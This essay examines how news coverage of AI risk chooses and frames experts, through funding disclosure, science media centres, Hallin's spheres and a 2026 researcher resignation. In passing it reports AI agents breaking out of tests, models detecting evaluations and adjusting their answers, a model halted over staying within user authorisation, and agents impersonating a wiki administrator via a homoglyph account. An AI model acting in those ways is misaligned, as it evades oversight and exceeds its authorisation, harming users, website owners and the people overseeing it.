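The best-known experiments on disclosure come from medicine and financial advice, and their results may not carry over fully to news about AI. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of made-up drug trials, varying the trials' quality and funder. The doctors had less confidence in a trial if a drug company had paid for it than if the government had, and the odds that they would prescribe the drug were about half as high. Some distrust is reasonable, because a summary can't show everything a company might have done to get the result it wanted. But the doctors marked down rigorous trials as well as poor ones, and readers could easily discount a good experiment on AI just because of who funded it.

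Disclosure can also change what the expert says. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the arrangement, perhaps because they felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Experts on AI have reputations to protect, so they may behave better than strangers in a laboratory. Still, like the guessers, a reader who learns that an AI company funds an expert knows which way the advice might lean but not how far.

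### When to print the funding

The argument for disclosure is that readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about, and reporters can find out about it much more easily than readers can. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

An expert's funding doesn't show that their claims are false. Funders often look for people who already agree with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on the dangers of AI more than a decade before Open Philanthropy began supporting the field in 2015, so its money can't explain how he came to his view. A reporter can check what an expert was saying before the grant arrived.

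Money can still affect the news without changing anybody's mind. Gans pointed out that reporters tend to use sources whom somebody else pays to be available. Naming the funder won't fix this, but a reporter who knows about it can try harder to reach other people.

Another objection is that almost everyone who knows much about advanced AI has taken money from somebody with an interest in it. Listing every expert's grants would take up space that the story needs for evidence, and readers would soon learn to skip the lists or distrust everybody equally. This is a strong argument against listing every grant, but it doesn't justify leaving out funding altogether.

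Disclosing only one side's funding is probably worse than disclosing both sides' or neither's. Suppose two sources have comparable interests, readers trust them equally, and learning of such an interest halves readers' trust in a source. If the reporter discloses both interests or neither, readers still trust the sources equally. If the reporter discloses only the interest of the source who warns of AI risk, readers trust that source half as much as the one who dismisses it, even though nothing about the two people justifies the difference. A story that followed Weiss-Blatt's advice exactly would have this fault, as would one that mentioned Andreessen's investments but described the Center for AI Safety only as a non-profit.

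Reporters therefore need to apply the same test to every source. They could ask how large the payment is, how recent it is, and whether the funder gains if readers believe the quoted claim. Gains should include political success as well as profit, or the test would exempt campaigning charities. As a rough rule, a story should mention the funding if it makes up more than a tenth of the expert's income or their organisation's budget, dates from the past three years, and comes from someone who would gain. Shares count for as long as the expert holds them. The three-year limit comes from medical journals and the one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, but using the same thresholds for everybody matters more than the exact figures.

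Suppose a story quotes Helen Marsh, an invented economist, as saying that licensing advanced AI would give China the lead. Her think tank gets 40 per cent of its budget from a venture capital firm with stakes in AI companies. The story should disclose this funding in the sentence that introduces her, because the money is substantial and current, and the firm would gain if the public turned against licensing.

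Peter Lund, a university computer scientist, says AI could escape human control. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $30,000 to support a student in his laboratory, which spends $2 million a year. The funder wants people to take this danger seriously, but the grant is old and came to 1.5 per cent of one year's budget. Mentioning it would suggest he depends on the funder, so the reporter should leave it out.

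Dana Ruiz left an AI company last year and still owns $3 million of its shares, which is most of her savings. She says the government should require outside tests of all advanced models. Such tests could hurt her financially by slowing her old company down, or help her by burdening its rivals more. Because she has so much money at stake, the reporter should mention the shares, but without implying that they explain her opinion. If she said her old company's models were safer than a competitor's, she would clearly gain from being believed, and readers should learn about the shares before the claim.

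### Membership of a movement

Whether an expert belongs to a movement such as effective altruism is a separate question from who funds them. A grant from Coefficient Giving doesn't make someone an effective altruist, since it has also supported malaria vaccine trials and campaigns to build more housing. Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Politico that many of its grantees in AI policy didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Someone can also belong to the movement without ever receiving a grant.

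The label is also hard for a source to answer. When critics raised AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, Katja Grace told Scientific American that she could "probably denounce EA or something". She then pointed to an article she had written on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and said her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people think. A source asked about a grant can give its date and amount, but nobody can prove that a movement hasn't influenced them. Printing "effective altruist" after one person's name without explanation mostly invites readers to judge that person by what they already think of the movement.

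Membership matters more when a story treats agreement among its sources as confirmation, because Goldman's point about gurus and followers then applies. The reporter could say that the sources come from the same circle, or replace one of them with someone who reached the view independently. Three investors who oppose regulation and put money into the same companies deserve the same treatment.

Close personal ties are a separate matter, and easier to report. When Politico published its story, Holden Karnofsky directed Open Philanthropy's AI strategy and was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. A reporter quoting him on Anthropic then should have mentioned the marriage, whatever he thought about effective altruism.

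## Do science media centres bring better AI experts into the news?

Science media centres are press offices that supply journalists with scientists' comments on science in the news. The British one also asks the scientists to declare their interests, which helps reporters on deadline, who seldom have time to look up an expert's grants and shares.

The UK Science Media Centre opened in London in April 2002, after a House of Lords committee looked for ways to renew public trust in science. It has ten staff and an income of about £775,000, according to its *Report and financial statements* (2025). In the year to March 2025 it held 51 press briefings and sent out 332 sets of comments.

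### From the event to the email

Some of these sets are about a study that a journal has shown to reporters under embargo before publishing it. For these sets, which the centre calls roundups, it asks researchers in the field for written comments on the study's strengths and weaknesses, then emails the comments to reporters before the embargo ends. Reporters can quote the comments directly or phone the researchers for more.

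A rapid reaction works much the same way, but without the embargo. When a story breaks, the centre asks suitable experts for comments and sends these to journalists. The Science Media Centre's *Journalist FAQs* (2016) explains that one story can produce several emails in a day because journalists wanted comments as soon as they were available.

News about AI risk mostly gets rapid reactions, because it tends to start with a company announcement, a resignation or a statement on a website. Experts have a few hours to respond, and sometimes no proper document to read.

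Other countries have copied the British centre. The Australian Science Media Centre had 6,702 experts on its database and 1,922 registered journalists, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25*. Media companies, universities, government and industry fund it, and each sponsor is limited to 10 per cent of its costs, according to its *current supporters* page. New Zealand's Science Media Centre gets public money through the business ministry. The German centre, in Cologne, grew out of an initiative by science journalists and has relied heavily on money from a charitable foundation. In the United States, SciLine is a philanthropically funded service at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, best known for finding suitable scientists for individual reporters who ask.

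### Ten experts on extinction

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* gave reporters comments from ten people on the May 2023 statement:

| Expert | Field and employer | View of the extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Noel Sharkey | AI and robotics, Sheffield | There is no existential threat, nor any evidence for one |
| Mhairi Aitken | Ethics, Alan Turing Institute | The idea is unrealistic and distracts from real risks |
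| Martyn Thomas | Computing, Gresham College | It is prudent to assume a threat if nobody can rule one out |
| Maria Liakata | Language processing, Queen Mary | People should discuss and reduce it, but misuse is more severe and immediate |
| Andrew Rogoyski | Innovation, Surrey | The threat could be real, perhaps through economic shock or false information |
| Nello Cristianini | AI, Bath | The signatories should say how extinction would happen |
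| Tony Cohn | Automated reasoning, Leeds | Human-level AI isn't imminent, but planning should start now |
| Carissa Véliz | Philosophy, Oxford | Serious harm to people and democracy is much likelier |
| Oscar Mendez Maldonado | Robotics and AI, Surrey | The warning is mostly about people misusing AI |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | AI, Oxford | The real threat is abuse by users, not misalignment |

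Two of the ten rejected the risk outright. Three accepted it at least in part, though counting Rogoyski among them is generous, and the other five fell somewhere in between. Seven worked in computing or AI, ranging from emeritus professors to a postdoctoral researcher. This is a much better spread than a story gets by quoting one person who warns of the risk and one who dismisses it, and readers would have heard from people who aren't famous.

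But a reporter could still take the usual pair from this list, one person who dismisses the risk and one who warns of it. Sharkey could be the first, and Thomas, who suggested that people might help one another enjoy whatever time is left, would fit the second role very well. The five in between are the least quotable and the easiest to drop.

The commenters also disagreed about what the signatories had signed. Cristianini complained that the 22 words didn't describe a single scenario, an objection that Freethink also published. Mendez Maldonado called the document "significantly more nuanced" than the headlines and said it warned about chemical weapons and weapons targeting. The statement mentions neither, so he was probably thinking of other material on the Center for AI Safety's website. A reporter who copied his comment without reading the statement would have misinformed readers.

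Eight of the ten replied when the centre asked about their interests. Four reported no conflict, and the other four listed posts, projects, grants or, in Cristianini's case, a book on why intelligent machines don't think like people. The centre noted that Thomas and Véliz didn't reply. Even with those gaps, readers get more information about the experts here than they would from most news stories.

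The centre archives everything it issues, so anyone with access to a newspaper database could search for a sentence from each comment and see which papers printed it. This would show whether reporters used the whole range of views or mostly quoted Sharkey and Thomas, but nobody seems to have published such a search.

### The reactions of September 2026

In September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI, New Zealand's science media centre published expert comments on whether one was possible. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) began with Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington. He said he would love a global agreement but found one hard to imagine in the current political climate. He complained that people heard only that AI would make them extinct or that it was all hype, and his own view was somewhere in between. He suspected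 technology companies of pushing the story for their own gain, but he wanted New Zealand to set up an institute to prepare for existential harms as well as existing ones.

Later that month OpenAI halted the release of a model over safety concerns, including whether it stayed within what users had authorised. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* opened with Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford. He said training a model to do better on the tests it had failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, said that testing one agent alone can't always predict how a group of agents will behave, and that the information released so far didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

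These comments are more useful than most from 2023, partly because the experts had a specific event to discuss. But Barez had to guess what OpenAI meant by staying within "scope and authorisation", since the company hadn't explained it publicly. Somebody at OpenAI could have told a reporter what the phrase meant, if the company allowed it.

The centres choose the questions as well as the experts. The British centre asked whether companies and governments should consider slowing down, or whether there is "too much dystopian narrative". SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) advertised a briefing with three leading Spanish specialists by asking how much of the story was science and how much was marketing. Both questions invite experts to take one of two sides. A good expert will decline to pick one, as Lensen more or less did, but a reporter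 who quotes an expert's answer may also repeat the question's framing.

### How much do the centres shape coverage?

The best-known research on this question concerns news coverage of embryo research. In 2006 the British government proposed to ban scientists from making embryos that combined human and animal material, which some researchers wanted as a source of stem cells. The UK centre helped the researchers make their case to journalists, and in 2008 Parliament allowed the work. *Selling Science?* (Andy Williams and Svetlana Gajevic, 2013) examined how national newspapers covered the argument. It found that science and health reporters, the people the centre mainly deals with, relied more on supporters of the research than other reporters did.

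This fits the idea that the centre influenced the coverage, but science reporters would probably have called more scientists anyway. Political reporters were covering a parliamentary dispute in which bishops and some MPs opposed the research. The comparison can't separate the centre's influence from the two groups' usual reporting habits.

It is clearer that reporters use what the centres send them. In one year, the Australian Science Media Centre sent out 673 expert comments in 103 sets of reactions and briefings, and counted 39,549 media clips from them, or about 59 per comment. These figures suggest that a few hundred comments can get wide coverage, but many of the clips may be copies of the same agency story on different websites. The total also covers every kind of science, so it doesn't show how much the centre affects news about AI.

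Science media centres want to influence how newspapers cover research. The UK Science Media Centre counts it as a success when newspapers ignore a poor study or move it from the front page to page eight. Readers benefit if the centre's experts have judged the study correctly, but if the experts make the same mistake, many newspapers may repeat it on the same day.

### Ready-made quotations, universities and industry money

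Critics worry that reporters will use emailed quotations instead of doing interviews. The centre answers that reporters can always follow up, and that journalists asked for this service. Both points are true, but a reporter who already has ten usable quotations has less reason to interview anyone.

A reporter who has only an emailed comment also can't ask follow-up questions. Rogoyski wrote "I think the threat could be real", and a reporter in a hurry could print those words as support for the extinction warning. But Rogoyski's next sentences are about lost jobs and disrupted supply chains, which he compared to the economic shocks of Covid and the war in Ukraine. A reporter who rang him could have asked whether he thought AI might kill everyone.

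Another complaint is that the centres favour established institutions. All ten experts in 2023 worked at universities or similar bodies. The British Science Media Centre selects people for their expertise and their "willingness and ability to engage with the media", according to its *for journalists* page. This probably favours confident speakers at places with a good press office. But a centre draws on many institutions, whereas the five researchers offered by the University of Washington's news office in a September 2026 Q&A on AI risk all came from that university.

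The angriest criticism is about funding. US Right to Know's *Science Media Centre promotes corporate views of science* calls the British centre a public relations agency that often defends its corporate funders' products. US Right to Know is a campaign group, and its examples are mostly food, chemical and nuclear companies. The centre's *funding* page does list Nestlé, AstraZeneca and the Nuclear Industry Association among more than 100 funders.

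The centre replies that funders have no say in which stories it covers or whom it quotes. It caps each funder's contribution at 5 per cent of the centre's income in the previous year, or about £40,000, with exceptions for the Wellcome Trust and the public body UK Research and Innovation. The Charity Commission's *Financial history SCIENCE MEDIA CENTRE* shows that government grants supplied about a fifth of the centre's income in the year to March 2024. The cap makes the centre unlikely to protect any one company for fear of losing its money. It is less reassuring to people who think a dozen companies from the same industry might have influence together.

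For AI risk, industry funding looks like a small problem so far. No frontier AI company appears on the August 2026 list of funders. The closest is probably the Ellison Institute of Technology, which gave between £10,000 and £19,999. Its founder, Larry Ellison, also co-founded Oracle, which provides data centres for OpenAI.

Universities are a more relevant group of funders. Nine of the ten experts from 2023 worked for institutions on the 2026 list, and the exception was Thomas at Gresham College. So many British research universities contribute that almost any ten academics would produce a similar result. The overlap therefore isn't evidence that universities buy publicity for their staff. But the centre depends on universities for both money and experts, so it has little reason to look elsewhere.

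### Specialists outside the universities

Science media centres may need to look beyond universities and public research institutes for experts on AI risk. In most sciences, the people who know a subject best work at those institutions, but many of the people who test and monitor the most capable AI models work for the companies that build them or for small non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research.

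Choosing AI academics in general is unlikely to reach specialists in existential risk. If Hinton is right that about 1 per cent of AI researchers work on the existential threat, ten picked at random would include one only about 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The 2023 list did slightly better than that because it included Schroeder de Witt, who was trying to bring cybersecurity and AI safety researchers together. He used his comment to argue that safety debates neglected cybersecurity.

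The centre quotes people from companies as well as academics. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, from October 2023, quoted Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of a start-up called Aligned AI. He discussed the claim that advanced AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity, and he addressed it more directly than most of the academics had in May. He also said that his company had made "substantial progress" on the problem, a claim that could benefit the company if newspapers printed it. Declarations of interest therefore matter more when the centre quotes specialists from industry.

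Staff at the largest companies are harder to recruit, because they would usually need to get permission to comment within a few hours. People at non-profits have more freedom and are easy to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, names the civil society groups that reviewed it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. A press officer could start with that list and add the evaluators who have tested the models in the news.

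At present, science media centres probably improve on the usual choice of an executive and a "godfather of AI". They offer more experts and a wider range of views, and the British centre discloses the experts' interests to reporters. They are better at explaining what a claim about AI means, or what evidence is missing, than at finding someone who has seen the evidence.

### Experts who may not exist

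Reporters can also find experts through commercial services, where they typically describe the story and wait for experts or their public relations agencies to respond. An agency seeks publicity for a client, whereas a science media centre looks for someone who knows the subject.

Waugh (2026) reports in the trade publication Press Gazette that Qwoted, an American service of this kind, has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts (*Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*). Some used AI to write their answers or commented on subjects they knew nothing about, and others didn't appear to exist.

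One of the banned profiles belonged to James Allen, a personal finance expert whom CBS News, the New York Post and Business Insider had featured. Qwoted flagged his account because he failed its identity checks and repeatedly submitted text that looked AI-generated. Allen's LinkedIn profile later disappeared, his company's website went blank, and he didn't answer Press Gazette's requests to prove he was real. Waugh names two other widely quoted people, Grace Carter and Dan Brown, who also seem to be invented.

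The usual motive is search traffic. When a respected news site quotes an expert and links to the expert's company, Google is more likely to show that company in its results. The link helps the company even if the expert is wrong or uninteresting.

Allen's subject was money, so his case doesn't show that anyone has invented an expert on AI extinction. But AI risk would suit a fake expert because real expertise in it can be hard to verify. A reporter can check a professor by ringing the university, but many real AI safety specialists have no university post, no degree in the subject and no journal papers. "Independent AI safety researcher" accurately describes some of the best-informed people in the field, but anyone can put it in a profile. Before quoting a stranger who uses that description, a reporter should find work by that person that other researchers have discussed, then ask one of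 those researchers whether they have met the person.

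## How do sourcing choices signal whether AI risk is a respectable concern?

A reporter who has found a real expert still has to decide how seriously to treat them. The reporter can present a warning of extinction as common sense, as one side of a reasonable argument or as an eccentric belief, and readers may well notice that framing before they consider any evidence.

### Hallin's three spheres

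The communication scholar Daniel Hallin described these three treatments in *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American news coverage of the Vietnam War. He drew a circle within a circle. The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, for views that journalists assume everybody shares, so they don't look for an opponent to quote. The ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, where politicians disagree in public and journalists try to be balanced. The area outside both is the sphere of deviance, for people and opinions that journalists ignore, mock or denounce.

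A view can move between spheres. Hallin found that critics of the Vietnam War got a better hearing once politicians in Washington were openly divided over it, and Bennett later found much the same with US funding for the contras. A view's sphere doesn't show whether it is true, because a view can move when somebody famous adopts it as well as when there is good evidence. The BBC had strong scientific evidence for moving climate change denial out of legitimate controversy in 2018, when it told its journalists that they didn't need a denier for balance.

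In a story about AI risk, the signs of each sphere would look roughly like this:

| Sign | Consensus | Legitimate controversy | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speaker | Someone who holds the view | Whoever made the news | Someone who finds the view strange |
| Last word | Someone who holds the view | Often the other side | A critic, or a joke by the reporter |
| Label | Job title | Job title, or matching labels for both sides | "Doomer", "guru", "prophet" |
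| Rebuttal | Nobody looks for one | One or two quotations | Most of the story |

The order of a story can affect how respectable a concern seems, even when the words stay the same. Suppose a story contains a report that AI agents broke out of a test, a researcher who fears extinction and a professor who calls the fear science fiction. The researcher seems to be explaining an event if the break-out comes first, but defending an odd belief if the professor does. Editors who need space have traditionally cut stories from the bottom, so a rebuttal in the last paragraph may disappear from shorter versions.

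The label "doomer" describes a temperament more than a claim. It covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, and people who put the chance at 10 per cent. Marcus writes of "Doomers" as though they were a political party and Jacob Coxon a member. The Information used a similar word in its headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. The title of software engineer Bryan Cantrill's reply to Coxon, "The contagion of fear" (cited in Willison, 2026), makes the belief sound like an illness. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, at least applied the word to the whole dispute instead of one side.

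These signs are easy to over-read. A story may have no rebuttal because the reporter thinks the warning is obviously right, or because nobody called back before the deadline. Different claims about AI can also fall in different spheres. In the same week, a newspaper might treat the need for safety tests as common sense, the risk of extinction as a matter for debate, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence as absurd.

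### From Hawking to Congress

Extinction by AI had some respectability as a subject before 2023, at least when someone famous enough raised it. In December 2014 Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. The BBC reported his warning respectfully and added a more hopeful view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, which is how journalists usually handle a legitimate controversy. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball remembers people treating Hawking's prophecies "with guru-like gravitas", although Hawking's expertise was in physics.

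At a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News read out Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and it drew laughter. Two months later, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the New York Times reported their warning without ridicule. The statement was milder than Yudkowsky's prediction, but the signatories' professional positions probably did more to change the tone.

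The change was uneven. In September 2025 the Times profiled Yudkowsky as a "prophet of doom", and according to Marcus its book review compared his and Nate Soares's book to Scientology. A year later, *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) complained that the newspaper was telling listeners that Coxon's resignation was a whistleblower's "rebellion" that would "change everything". Different journalists produce the newspaper's profiles, reviews and podcasts, so this doesn't show that its editors changed their minds, but readers could still have got opposite impressions from it.

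Politicians were also taking up the issue by then. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would pursue a law to pause advanced AI development, and the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI. Hallin's middle sphere consists mostly of open argument among politicians, so these statements are better evidence of a shift than any headline.

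Journalists soon began to examine their own coverage. On 19 September, the public radio programme On the Media broadcast WNYC Studios' *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). Three days later, the Irish Times published Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) and complained in its summary that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

### Who Jacob Coxon was

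Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text. He was not a safety researcher. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), and said he was leaving the industry altogether.

Jacob Coxon spent most of those three years at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to an interview he gave to Axios, reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Other reports gave figures as low as six weeks. Marcus thinks some of the false figures may have come from an inaccurate AI-written profile.

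Anthropic's employees can't keep any of their shares unless they stay six months. Coxon left two months too early and gave up all of his, so he told Axios he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he was advertising Anthropic. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, and a story that mentions the shares he gave up should also mention the ones he kept. The OpenAI shares don't give him an obvious motive for the warning, since he had accused OpenAI of recklessness too.

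He was better placed to make some of his claims than others. He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives toned this down for the press. Someone who had worked at both companies could know this. He also said that models now realise when someone is testing them and take it into account in their answers, and that this had become routine in his work. A reporter could have checked that with a researcher who runs such tests. He also predicted that AI would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, which pretraining experience only partly qualifies someone to forecast.

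Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared that competition would push teams to cut corners in future. "Whistleblower" is therefore a doubtful label, because readers expect a whistleblower to have exposed wrongdoing. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, used the word in the headline of Kanchwala's article, even though the article included Coxon's denial. "Researcher who resigned" would have been a duller but more accurate description.

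### The first two days

Coxon's resignation became public on 8 September through a long post on X and an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, published by the marketing trade site ContentGrip, reconstructs what followed as a lesson for corporate communications staff. It reports nearly 76 million views overnight and 115 million by the next day. The Associated Press (AP) wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

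The AP's report, published on 9 September as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), relied almost entirely on those posts. It quoted only Coxon, with no safety researcher, sceptic or anyone who studies AI's present harms. Coxon hadn't answered the AP's messages, and neither company had replied yet. The story gave some background on the summer's AI break-outs, the companies' plans to sell shares, and Anthropic's earlier promise to put safety first when it conflicts with speed.

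The AP story probably had no rebuttal because the AP regarded the resignation as the news, though by Hallin's scheme the omission could also mean that it regarded the danger as common sense. The reporter attributed every alarming claim to Coxon, the protective habit Tuchman described, and asked the companies to respond because Coxon had accused them. But the reporter didn't mention that Coxon worked on pretraining or that he had joined Anthropic only that year. The AP wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both Anthropic and OpenAI", which some readers will have taken to mean three years at each.

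The AP also left out the most important corroboration. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, had already posted that "Jacob is correct here" and given his estimate of more than 10 per cent. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also confirmed publicly that people inside the company held such fears.

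Stanciuc's article for The Next Web, which included Hubinger's post, appeared hours before MPR News published the AP story. Hubinger's agreement gave readers the view of someone who works on the problem itself, which Coxon couldn't. His admission about the missing plan is probably more informative than his percentage, because he is in a good position to know whether his own team has one. But he and Coxon worked for the same company, so they may have shared assumptions as well as evidence.

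Stanciuc called Hubinger "a serving executive", while Philip Ball wrote that Hubinger and Coxon "might be mere foot soldiers". The first description would probably lead readers to imagine someone who helps run Anthropic, and the second a junior employee. Hubinger leads an alignment research team, and saying so is more informative than either description and takes only a few more words.

Television added fame and emotion. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god." Her reaction was natural, but by responding with shock she more or less accepted the estimate, when she could have asked what it was based on. Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave another warning on Joe Rogan's podcast.

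Anthropic did not immediately respond to HuffPost's request for comment. A spokesperson later said that the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building its models with strong safeguards, but didn't contradict Coxon or Hubinger about what people at the company believed. The early stories contained little disagreement partly because Anthropic wasn't disputing the most alarming claim.

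### Objections to his authority

Critics soon disagreed. Bode argued that the press had built a panic on the "vibes" of Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months and offered no evidence. He joked that this was barely long enough to learn the lunch menu, but he ignored Coxon's years at OpenAI. His complaint about evidence is stronger, because Coxon's posts didn't explain how AI would kill everyone. But Bode also describes Coxon's main fear as sentient software. Coxon had written about systems that improve themselves, hack and gain power, none of which requires consciousness, so Bode was partly attacking a claim that Coxon hadn't made.

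Marcus also rejects the forecast, but he defended Coxon against other attacks. Some people had called Coxon an entry-level employee, which Marcus considers absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Others, without real evidence, had called Coxon a Democratic operative.

Landymore (2026) reported on posts from two deleted or renamed X accounts in *These Strongly Appear to Be the Old Tweets of That Anthropic Employee*, published on 1 October. An archived page from 2021 shows the first account under Coxon's name, but the evidence for the second is thinner. In a 2022 post, the writer told people to compare old climate change headlines with the world around them, because "nothing is happening". The posts fit what Coxon said on Fox News in September, when he agreed with President Trump that doomsday scenarios about global warming had been overplayed.

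Goldman would count the posts as part of Coxon's track record. Someone who misjudged a well-studied danger may misjudge a poorly understood one, so the posts are a fair reason to give Coxon's own forecast less weight. They have no bearing on whether his colleagues are afraid, and Hubinger independently confirmed that they are. Landymore also overstates the comparison by calling climate change a definite threat to the existence of all life on the planet. Climate scientists expect it to do enormous harm, but they don't predict the end of all life.

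In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence, objects that reporters left out Coxon's past. He grants that Coxon is a capable researcher who won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied at Cambridge, but points out that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", in 2021. The following year, Coxon reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip", since the records naming recipients no longer seem to be public.

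A reporter applying the three-year limit that medical journals use could leave out the grant, which was also small compared with a salary at OpenAI. Goertzel's complaint about the order of events is more useful. Many readers would have assumed that Coxon became frightened by what he saw at work. If he already feared advanced AI when he took the job, his resignation is weaker evidence that anything he saw there was alarming. Reporters could have asked him when he began to worry and what, if anything, had changed his mind since. Goertzel also suggests that effective altruists planned a campaign, but a fellowship, a scholarship and a well-timed resignation don't establish that.

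### Who booked the interviews

On 24 September, the technology news site Pirate Wires offered more direct evidence of organisation. It reported that DEY, a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety figures as clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said that he wasn't working with any third party. One source with "direct knowledge" also told the site that DEY had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the site's summary of its findings on a conservative forum, in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. The summary relies on unnamed sources and includes no reply from Coxon or DEY.

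The allegation that Coxon hired a firm to schedule his interviews describes an ordinary practice. Hundreds of journalists must have wanted to speak to him after his post spread, and AI executives have whole departments for this work. But if he denied using the firm after it had started work, the denial was false, and that would count against him as a witness. The summary doesn't say when he made the denial or when the firm started. The allegation about Soares is more serious because, if it is right, the firm knew about the resignation beforehand and arranged for a like-minded expert to be available when reporters looked for one.

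The Wall Street Journal's exclusive shows that the announcement involved some planning, but Coxon could have arranged that himself. A day after the Pirate Wires report, the conservative site RedState published *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). The headline put "whistleblower" in quotation marks and treated the accounts of unnamed sources as proof. Although a publicist's involvement doesn't make a warning false, it should affect how a reporter interprets the agreement between Coxon and Soares, because readers may assume that two experts who appear on the same day are speaking independently.

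### The researchers who weren't there

Other critics cared less about Coxon than about the people the coverage left out. Philip Ball found "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from. He thinks journalists assumed that the people who make AI must know best. He also thinks the industry has taught the public to believe in brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Natasha Lennard similarly complained in the Intercept that the coverage left out researchers who study the harm AI already does.

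Bode lists some of that harm, including pollution, damage to workers and artists, and companies using AI to automate systems that already treat people badly. He links to a report on a lawsuit over software that allegedly forced elderly patients out of rehabilitation and nursing homes. The patients, their lawyers and researchers who study such software could have told reporters about a danger that doesn't depend on a forecast.

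Ball's theory that the industry imposed the story doesn't fit this case well. Coxon was accusing the two companies of gambling with people's lives, and one of them was slow to respond. Ball could answer that the accuser and the accused both assume AI will soon be immensely powerful, so their quarrel leaves that assumption unchallenged. This is the most convincing part of his criticism. A reader could have followed the story for two days through Coxon, Hubinger, Hinton and Kokotajlo without hearing anyone doubt that AI will soon be that powerful.

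Whether reporters should have quoted researchers who study AI's present harms depends on the story. A specialist in discrimination has no particular authority on whether a superintelligent AI could escape human control, and quoting one only to call that fear a distraction would produce another story that sets one expert against another. But by 9 September members of Congress were proposing laws. Someone who studies AI's effects on patients or workers has at least as much to offer on what a legislature should do about AI first as someone who trained models, so reporters had no good reason to leave these researchers out.

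The usual reply to Ball and Lennard is that newsrooms can report both concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others about its immediate effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't reduce their worry about immediate harm, which was greater to begin with.

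These results count against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. They don't settle the complaint about sourcing, because editors have limited reporters and front-page space. A newsroom that spends a week on Coxon may not cover the nursing homes, even if its readers would have cared. Counting stories about present harms before, during and after September 2026 would show whether this happened.

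The two concerns also overlap more than either side tends to admit. Moody (2026) described how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. They impersonated its administrator by creating an account with the same name, except that a Cyrillic letter replaced a Latin one. The incident harmed a real website, and people worried about losing control of AI could also cite it as evidence. A reporter could have asked both groups of researchers about it.

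### What sourcing can and can't explain

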